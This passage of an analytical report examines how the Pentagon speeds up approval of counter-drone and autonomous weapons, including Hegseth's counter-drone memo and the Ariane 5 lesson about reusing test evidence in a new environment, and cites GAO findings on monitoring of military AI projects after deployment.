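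However, these figures cover hits and misses, not strikes on the wrong people, and they come mostly from interviews and wartime claims. Many of the fast updates also change radio frequencies, navigation or the final approach to a target that a pilot has already chosen, and a drone with a bad radio update usually misses or crashes. Ukraine's experience is therefore a good argument for releasing that kind of update within days, but much weaker evidence that developers can safely change what a drone selects as a target at the same speed. A military could separate the two kinds of software and test each on its own, so that an urgent radio fix doesn't have to wait for a new classifier to be tested.

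### The counter-drone memorandum

The Pentagon has applied some of this reasoning to counter-drone equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 28 September in which Hegseth told officials to treat delays in their reviews as operational risks. The memo covers bases and other sites in the United States and applies whether or not the equipment is autonomous.

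Three of its rules concern existing evidence. If another service or agency has approved a configuration or use, or accepted a test result, officials must use that paperwork to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat, according to Executive Gov. Once a service has reviewed a weapon's safety, it may review the same "system, configuration and use case" again only if a material change has added a new risk. That wording comes from the department's press release, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approvals, which may carry conditions or an end date, while the longer paperwork continues.

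Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. The changes Vincent reports concern lawyers rather than tests. The new copy drops references to a deputy general counsel and requires completed legal reviews to go through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, JIATF-401. Officials must also report each delay or denial to the task force as a "risk of inaction".

There is a good case for these rules. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in growing numbers, and a safety board may overlook the risk of leaving a base without a working defence. If the Army has tested an interceptor's warhead for accidental detonation, the Navy learns little by repeating the test on the same warhead. Duplicate reviews also take staff away from testing in conditions that nobody has tried, which matters more now that the Pentagon's operational test office is so much smaller. Hegseth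 has not waived the law or existing rules on using the weapons.

The term "same system" is dangerous because it can hide a change in the weapon's surroundings. An unaltered launcher has the same configuration at a desert range as at a base beside a busy harbour. The use case, "stop small drones", may look the same on a form, and the threat may be identical, down to the model of quadcopter. Yet the coastal example shows that the failure rate can rise 14-fold without any change to the weapon.

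Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on its first flight, in June 1996. Engineers had reused navigation software that worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket picked up sideways speed much faster, and one number grew too large for the space the program reserved for it. The inquiry found that nobody had tested the navigation unit with Ariane 5's flight path. The software's good record on Ariane 4 did not show that it would work on that path.

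The memo lets officials avoid this mistake by treating a new environment as a material change. For weapons that need senior review, Directive 3000.09 similarly lists a substantially different operating environment as a reason for a new review. But base defences are mostly exempt from that review, and the memo's incentives favour approval. A refusal needs a signed explanation, and a requester who hears nothing for 30 days must notify Hegseth's office. An official who only suspects that the coast is different has to argue against an approval already granted for the desert.

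One inexpensive remedy would be to attach to each approval a list of the conditions in which testers gathered the evidence, with the number of trials in each. Vincent reports that JIATF-401 will keep a store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, and it could add these lists. A base could compare its own conditions with the list in an afternoon and test only where they differ. Interim approvals would then be a sensible way to start, provided they expire unless somebody supplies the missing results.

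### Monitoring after deployment

Interim approvals and staged releases protect people only if somebody monitors how the weapon performs. In October 2026, GAO examined how the Pentagon applies its guidelines on responsible AI, which encourage monitoring in use. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each for its report *Artificial Intelligence*. The ten included the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

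EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven of the ten respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other three did not know. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so some of the plans may have changed. GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 by February 2026 and probably has more. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, the share of all projects whose respondents did not know could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The seven who said yes were describing intentions, and the projects include target recognition and other kinds of AI that may never control a weapon.

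The department's follow-through gives more reason for concern than the survey does. By April 2026 it had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, and the council that coordinates the work had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO recommended a charter for the council and enough staff for the division that runs the programme. The Pentagon agreed to both but had carried out neither by late October. The guidelines are only a memo, as GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ, so a project team that ignores them breaks no formal instruction.

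Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true for some projects, but it is a weak argument against monitoring, which happens after troops receive the weapon and need not delay it. Monitoring can even save time, because officials can approve a weapon on less evidence if they know they will hear about its mistakes.

According to The National Law Review, the office that manages uncrewed systems is expected to handle developmental testing under Project Agincourt, and a new joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. This could shorten the path from a fault in the field to a corrected version, since the people who see the fault would also run the tests, but they would be judging weapons that they are under orders to field quickly. GAO's earlier audit of weapons testing offered a modest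 safeguard, recommending formal agreements with users on how programmes will gather their feedback during development and testing (Jamison, 2025, *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*). For an autonomous weapon, such an agreement could continue after fielding and require crews to report near misses, such as a helicopter that the system tracked as a drone before someone disarmed the system.
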